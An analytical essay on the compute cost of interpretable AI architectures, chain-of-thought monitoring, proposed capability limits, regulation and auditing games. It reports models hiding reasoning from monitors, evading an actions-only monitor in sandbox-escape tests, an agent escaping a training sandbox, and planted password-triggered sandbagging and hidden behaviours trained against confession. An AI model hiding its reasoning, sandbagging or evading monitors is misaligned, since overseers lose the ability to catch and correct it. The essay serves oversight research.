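In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He also suggested that if export controls gave democracies a lead of one or two years, they could use part of it to work on interpretability. At 3-fold a year, a lead of that length would offset a multiplier of 3 to 9. But Amodei wanted time to develop better tools for examining ordinary models, and he didn't propose that Anthropic change its architecture.

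OpenAI has done the most expensive work on readable designs, and it presents that work as a complement to the study of dense models. It called the project "a very ambitious bet" when it announced the sparse-circuit research. It added that more efficient training methods "might be easier to put in production", so it has at least expressed interest in a cheaper design.

Google DeepMind has moved further from the idea. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and colleagues explained that their team had turned from complete reverse-engineering to problems where interpretability could help soon, using measurable tasks to check progress. A team with those priorities has little reason to ask its company for an 8-fold increase in training compute. It could reasonably ask for an increase of a few percent if the benefit on those tasks were clear, but nobody has yet shown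 such a benefit for bilinear layers.

Labs sometimes accept a delay for safety. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and said it did so "at a real competitive cost". A one-month pause delays a lab as much as a multiplier of 1.10 would at growth of 3-fold a year, or 1.24 at 13-fold. But a pause like this responds to a specific incident and ends when the lab is satisfied, whereas a readable architecture would slow the lab for as long as it used the design.

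### Visible reasoning as a precedent

Labs have already faced a smaller version of this choice with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can check those steps for signs of misbehaviour, so labs get some readability without a special architecture.

Chain-of-thought monitoring works because a standard transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps in a row the model can do before it has to write something. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several labs, argues that long serial reasoning therefore has to pass through the visible text. A model that needs such reasoning to plan a serious cyberattack would have to leave a record of it there. The argument is weaker for designs that let the model take more steps before writing each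 token.

OpenAI has even proposed using extra compute to get this kind of readability. A smaller model that reasons for longer can often match a larger model that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but it uses more compute for each answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced the term "monitorability tax" for this extra compute. *Monitoring Monitorability* measures monitorability by multiplying the share of bad behaviour that a monitor catches by the share of innocent behaviour that it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

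This tradeoff is easier for a lab to accept than one built into the architecture, because the lab can make it on some tasks and not others, and can stop at any time. The lab has to choose an architecture before training, and any resulting loss of capability then affects every user of the model.

#### How well labs have protected it

OpenAI continued to rely on visible reasoning in 2026. In April, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the company's test data for it and called it an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. But the company's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor. According to its September system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, the model's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

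Part of the reason may be a design choice. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved Astra's performance also makes it reveal less of its thinking. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that "some architectural changes" improve a model's ability to reason without visible text. Getting better at predicting text, which every lab wants its models to do, also improves this ability. The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent.

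The same study found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can make models better at controlling what their visible reasoning shows. OpenAI had earlier found that this ability decreased with further training and was unlikely to be a major risk at the time.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to measure and report monitorability. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after Astra's release he warned against a race into unmonitorability. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This commitment is serious, but it sets no threshold that an outsider could check.

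Labs have found it hard to keep even a rule that requires almost no sacrifice. They generally try not to reward or punish a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, because that could teach it to hide its reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both broke this rule by accident. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

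The UK AI Security Institute has tracked the decline in monitorability from outside the labs. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit and monitor. By December 2026 the institute had published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. Recent models told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes also evaded an actions-only monitor more often than earlier models did. The institute concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

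The precedent of visible reasoning gives little reason to expect labs to accept an 8-fold cost voluntarily. Labs got visible reasoning at almost no extra cost and said publicly that they valued it, yet they still adopted changes that weakened it. But its decline also makes the alternatives more valuable. OpenAI had already called full reliance on visible reasoning "a brittle strategy" in its 2025 sparse-circuit announcement. A lab that can no longer read its models' reasoning may accept a higher cost for a readable architecture than it would today, particularly if post-hoc tools also prove inadequate.

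### Paying the tax on only part of the work

A lab could keep an ordinary architecture for its flagship model and use a readable model where mistakes matter most. The delay calculation gives a rough estimate of the lost capability. With a multiplier of 8, the readable model would be about as capable as an ordinary model from 10 months to two years earlier. That is capable enough for many fixed tasks, such as screening applications against written rules.

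A frontier lab could easily afford to train a readable model. If an ordinary model of the right size takes 1 percent of the flagship's training compute, a readable version that needs 8 times as much compute takes 8 percent. Serving costs would also stay low as long as few requests needed the readable model.

People tend to want the most capable model for the decisions with the highest stakes. A hospital might prefer an opaque model that makes fewer mistakes to a readable one that makes more. A readable assistant for loan decisions also wouldn't reduce the danger from an opaque flagship model that runs software agents inside the lab. A readable model could monitor those agents, but the agents may be able to deceive a weaker monitor, even one that people understand well.

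A second option is to train an interpretable companion to the dense model, as OpenAI's bridged sparse models do on a tiny scale. Customers would still get the dense model at full speed. If the lab ran the companion on 1 percent of traffic and it took 100 times the compute per token, it would double the serving bill. If it took 1.22 times the compute, it would add about 1.2 percent. A companion that needs much more compute than the dense model is therefore practical only for rare checks or for research before release. It also helps only if it computes in the same way as the dense model.

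### Sharing the tax among labs

If every lab lost the same amount of capability by adopting interpretable architectures, none would fall behind because of it. No agreement exists to adopt them together, but in late 2026 the labs began to discuss an agreement on capability.

On November 22, Pachocki published OpenAI's history of perplexity and proposed that labs adopt common limits based on it. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which also defines a compute multiplier. OpenAI measures it on private code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 at the point where models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects the next jump in capability at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, perhaps as early as 2027.

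OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the proposal on November 30 in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to pass each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that they didn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

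A limit of this kind would make a readable design much easier to adopt, because a slower lab could catch up while its rivals waited at the same loss. At 3-fold efficiency gains a year, a two-year wait would offset a multiplier of 9, more than the ParityTransformer's 8. If training compute also grew 4-fold a year, a one-year wait would offset a multiplier of 12. The agreement could also reward readability directly by letting a lab move past the limit sooner if it understood its model well enough to show that the model was safe.

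Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's losses and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that it doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but The Rupture Brief reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index Kaplan used. OpenAI's later o3 scores 149 at roughly the same loss, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

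Labs held to a limit only on loss would therefore have a strong incentive to put their spare compute into reinforcement learning instead of readability, even though the limit could give them time to adopt a readable architecture. Kaplan warns that this may be the more dangerous path, and most readable designs have not been tested with reinforcement learning.

Loss figures are also hard to compare between labs, because each lab measures loss on its own code. This matters less when measuring the capability penalty of a readable design, because a lab can train an ordinary and a readable model, test both on the same private code and calculate the multiplier without another lab's data. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish such a comparison as easily as they published their loss curves, and it would replace much of the guesswork about the penalty at larger scales.

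An agreement to share the tax would still need enforcement, since a lab that secretly dropped an 8-fold tax would gain 10 months to two years on the others. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside labs and using independent testers. These inspectors could easily confirm from a model's files that it had a bottleneck or mostly zero weights, but they would find it much harder to confirm that the readable parts did the important work, because a model like Steerling can pass information through its residual. Mowshowitz reports that Altman has pointed to a White House accord under which labs agreed to develop safety standards, which gives them a starting point for negotiations. Without an enforceable agreement, or a law that binds them all, each lab has reason to avoid the tax and let its rivals bear it.

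## What evidence would justify requiring such designs by law

No current law requires developers to use an interpretable architecture. Legislators have instead asked them for explanations, documents and tests.

### What current law demands

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring interpretability. Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The article does not specify an architecture, so a developer could try to comply by pairing an ordinary model with a good post-hoc tool. According to the National Law Review, an amendment of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for uses such as hiring and credit assessment from August 2026 to December 2027.

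Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that seriously harms them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank might explain that the system produced a risk score, that missed payments raised the score, and that an employee then refused the loan. The bank doesn't have to know how the network computed the score.

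Annex XI requires developers of general-purpose models to document the architecture, the number of parameters and the reasons for key design choices. Regulators can therefore find out why a lab chose a dense model, but the annex doesn't let them demand a different design.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a safety chapter for the few developers of the most advanced models. Its Measure 5.1, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), commits them to safety measures that keep systemic risks acceptable. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, though *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes exemptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for developers who can't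 find a qualified evaluator. Developers may show compliance in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. But in many cases the code calls for those who follow it to adopt at least the state of the art, so an interpretable design shown to work could become expected practice without a new law.

US rules on credit denials are older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the principal reasons, at least on request. Telling the applicant that their score was too low isn't enough. The lender can use any kind of model, provided the reasons are accurate.

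California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Neither law requires developers to use a particular architecture.

Two bills in Congress would go further. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes two of them, the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. An interpretable model could have these capabilities as easily as an opaque one. The sponsors' summary, Sanders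 and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also defines superintelligence by what a system can do.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need approval before deployment, and the department might be able to make readability a condition of that approval. However, Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass.

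### Rudin's argument and language models

The best-known case for requiring interpretable models is Rudin's 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. It mainly concerns models that make predictions from records, such as a defendant's age and criminal history.

She argued that a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in places, because if it matched the model on every input, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for one defendant in ten, and a judge can't tell which ones.

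Rudin also argued that interpretable models are often just as accurate. On many datasets, a large number of very different models predict about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If $f^*$ is the best model and $L$ measures error, the Rashomon set contains every model within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of it:

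$$\{\,f : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon\,\}$$

When many different models are about equally accurate on a task, at least one of them is likely to be simple enough for people to read. Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Broward County in Florida, three short rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS.

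Cynthia Rudin proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable ones are on the same task.

The argument that interpretable models can match the accuracy of opaque ones is much weaker for language models. Accuracy at predicting whether someone will be arrested again soon levels off, and many models tie, because the outcome depends on many things that no record contains. Language models' loss, however, keeps falling as compute grows, so a constraint that wastes compute leaves a model measurably worse. Any tolerated gap in loss also has to be very small, because at frontier scale closing even a tiny gap takes a great deal of extra training text.

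The measured penalties are consistent with this, since SoLU and bilinear layers make little of the model readable and the two sparse designs take many times the compute. A developer may therefore be able to build an equally capable readable model, but only if it can pay for the extra compute. A lab that already spends all it can on its best model could truthfully reply that no interpretable model performs as well, and Rudin's main rule would then not apply.

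The case for her rule would be stronger for models a year or two behind the frontier, where a lab could spare the extra compute. It is strongest for decisions based on records, such as credit scoring, which may not need a language model at all.

Her objection to post-hoc explanations applies to language models too, since an incomplete explanation may leave out the dangerous part. But the readable designs are only partly readable, so an auditor would still need post-hoc tools for a ParityTransformer's attention layers or for the 32 ordinary layers of Steerling-8B.

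### Requiring a design or a result

A building code can set a design standard, such as brick walls of a certain thickness, or a performance standard, such as walls that withstand fire for two hours. In AI law, a design standard might require a bottleneck before every MLP layer, while a performance standard might require developers to show that auditors can find hidden behaviour in a model, however it was built.

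A design standard is easier to enforce, because inspectors can look for a bottleneck in the model's files. It also protects the first lab to adopt a readable design, since domestic rivals would have to follow. If every lab used similar architectures, engineers would have a reason to write fast kernels and tune training recipes for them, which could reduce the capability loss. The benefit also wouldn't depend on auditors guessing which behaviours to look for.

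Legislators risk requiring the wrong design. In June 2022, SoLU appeared to make more neurons readable with no loss of performance, but 16 months later Anthropic called the whole approach non-viable. If legislators had required SoLU from the start, amending the law could have taken longer than those 16 months.

Developers could also satisfy the wording of such a law without making their models much easier to understand. A loosely written law might change nothing, because labs could call their existing mixtures of experts interpretable, as Herbst and colleagues do. A stricter law could set a minimum readability score, but even untrained models score well on some readability measures.

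A national mandate would also give foreign labs an advantage, and some companies would probably move their training abroad. Sanders and Casar pair their proposed ban with international agreements and export controls, and a burdensome design mandate would need something similar.

A performance standard wouldn't require legislators to choose a design. An ordinary model could pass if it had good post-hoc tools, while an interpretable-by-design model could fail if auditors missed a back door in it. The law also wouldn't need rewriting whenever someone invented a better method. However, auditors can test only for behaviours that someone thought to include, and labs may learn to prepare their models for the test. If no frontier model could pass, the standard would effectively ban frontier models, which legislators might want but should know before they vote.

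Because these designs are still immature, a performance standard is safer than a mandate for one architecture. Such a mandate would make sense only if auditors regularly found behaviours in interpretable models that they missed in dense ones.

### What auditing games have found

Researchers test this kind of detection with auditing games. One team plants a behaviour in a model, and a second team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

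The UK's AI Security Institute ran a game about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. The red team trained five models. Some underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and the rest were harmless decoys. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) counts a model as sandbagging only if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task.

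The blue team tried ten methods. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports very little success with black-box methods, which use only a model's outputs, because the red team had trained its models to imitate weaker ones closely. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, worked better until the red team added odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages, that set off false alarms. Fine-tuning a model on a single correct example from the test restored its full performance every time, but also improved the decoys. According to the researchers' summary of the game, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly with black-box methods and probes, and two once it could fine-tune them.

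The largest test so far favoured black-box methods. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. It also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

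With an ordinary chat interface, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The most helpful added tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised the rate to 58.0 percent. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped little overall, though they did help with a model that was quietly sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified that behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE and 1 without, but in 15 with either of two black-box tools.

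The results also depended on how the team had trained the target. When models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession, tools that look inside the model raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With the stronger training against confession, the same tools did worse on average than the chat interface alone. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on the chat interface by more than 2.1 points.

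The two studies probably disagree because their models had different kinds of hidden behaviour. Many of the AuditBench behaviours show up in a model's output if someone finds the right prompt, while the sandbagging models' outputs revealed almost nothing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) offers some support for this from medical models with planted biases. Black-box auditing succeeded more often on models that stated their bias more often (correlation 0.79). All three methods of looking inside the models helped auditors find racial bias, but one of them, steering, made age bias harder to find.

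A readable architecture should therefore help most with behaviour that leaves no trace in the text. Nobody appears to have tested this by running an auditing game on a model that is interpretable by design. Weight-sparse models are too small to hold something like a secret political loyalty, but Steerling-8B is large enough. Researchers could plant the same behaviours in it and in LLaDA, an ordinary diffusion model of the same size.

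They would first have to check that the planting worked. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B, and found that only 7 clearly showed their intended behaviour. An auditor who correctly found nothing in the others would have been marked wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, recognisable part of a model.

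### Evidence that would support a mandate

No law or regulator has set out what evidence a readable design would need. The four requirements below are a proposal based on the results and failures described so far.

**The capability gap at several sizes and after reinforcement learning.** Researchers should train the readable design and a strong ordinary one at four or more compute budgets, tuning both with equal care. The largest budget should be at least $10^{24}$ operations, about 1/500 of Grok 4's. At the earlier price of $140 million for $10^{26}$ operations, the ordinary model would cost about $1.4 million and a readable one with a multiplier of 8 about $11 million, which a frontier lab could easily afford. Extrapolating over a 500-fold gap instead of a million-fold one would also narrow the range in the earlier hypothetical from 2.1–6.2 to 1.4–2.3. Both models should then go through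 the same reinforcement learning, because loss no longer predicts much of what a frontier model can do.

Evidence could come from blind audits with equal compute budgets. Red teams should plant the same behaviours in a readable model and a dense model of equal capability, confirm that the behaviours are present, and mix in harmless decoys. The dense model's auditors should get as much compute as the readable model needed in extra training. If the readable model takes 8 times as much compute to train, the auditors would have seven dense-model training runs' worth for post-hoc tools, more than twice what Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition seems to need.

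There must also be many audits. Distinguishing a 60 percent detection rate from a 50 percent one takes about 390 independent audits of each kind of model, assuming the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a 20-point difference takes about 90. AuditBench has 896 runs for each set of tools, but they cover only 14 behaviours, so they provide far less evidence than 896 independent audits would.

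Requiring these designs by law would take evidence that models stay readable after further training. A lab that uses a model's readable parts to catch bad behaviour may end up rewarding versions of the model that hide it elsewhere. Auditors should therefore repeat their tests after ordinary instruction training, after reinforcement learning, and after a red team has deliberately trained the model to evade them. Steerling's overlap grew after instruction training, which gives reason to worry that readability won't last, as do the AuditBench results with stronger training against confession.

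The designers should state which computations people can't interpret and measure how much the model depends on them. The red team should also have this information and try to plant behaviours in those computations. In a ParityTransformer, these are the attention layers. If auditors catch behaviours that pass through the bottlenecks but miss those carried by attention, the law would mainly lead developers, or the training process, to put behaviours where auditors won't find them.

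A design could pass the first of these tests and fail the rest, as SoLU might. But legislators could act before a design passes all four, by adopting Rudin's weaker proposal and requiring the largest developers to publish the measured capability loss from at least one interpretable design. Developers in the EU already have to document the reasons for their design choices, so this would be a modest addition there.

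### How much detection a multiplier has to buy

Even a design that passed every test might cost more than it was worth. Suppose a new model has a probability $p$ of containing a dangerous hidden behaviour, which would cause damage $H$ if nobody found it. A readable design raises the chance of finding it by $\Delta d$. Developing the ordinary model, including experiments, takes compute worth $K$, and the readable design multiplies that by $m$. The extra spending pays for itself as long as

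$$(m-1)\,K \le p\,H\,\Delta d$$

so the highest acceptable multiplier is

$$m_{\max} = 1 + \frac{p\,H\,\Delta d}{K}$$

Suppose $K$ is $2 billion and $p$ is 2 percent. The table gives the highest acceptable multiplier for two levels of damage.

| Gain in detection | Damage of $500 billion | Damage of $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| 20 points | 2 | 11 |
| 50 points | 3.5 | 26 |

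The ParityTransformer's multiplier of 8 adds $14 billion. To justify that, it would have to raise detection by 14 percentage points in the case with the larger damage. With the smaller damage, even perfect detection wouldn't be enough. Weight-sparse transformers, with a multiplier of 100, add $198 billion, which no improvement in detection would justify in either case. Bilinear layers, with a multiplier of 1.06, would need a gain of only 1.2 points with the smaller damage and about 0.1 points with the larger, but nobody has shown that they improve detection at all.

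These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on $p$ and $H$, and experts disagree enormously about both. Someone who thinks a hidden behaviour could cause human extinction will accept almost any multiplier that reliably improves detection. The formula also assumes that a lab fixes whatever its auditors find, and it ignores the benefits people lose while waiting for a slower lab. If the readable model also added $1.1 billion a quarter to the cost of serving users, as in the earlier estimate, a year of use would raise the ParityTransformer's required gain from 14 points to about 18.

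The gain also has to be measured against the best available audit of an ordinary model. If auditors with only a chat interface find 35.5 percent of hidden behaviours in a dense model, and a readable design raises that to 58 percent, the gain of 22.5 points would justify a multiplier of about 12 with the larger damage. But Sheshadri and colleagues achieved the same improvement on an ordinary model just by giving the auditor a better way to prompt it. Against that audit, the readable design would gain nothing, and the highest acceptable multiplier would be 1.
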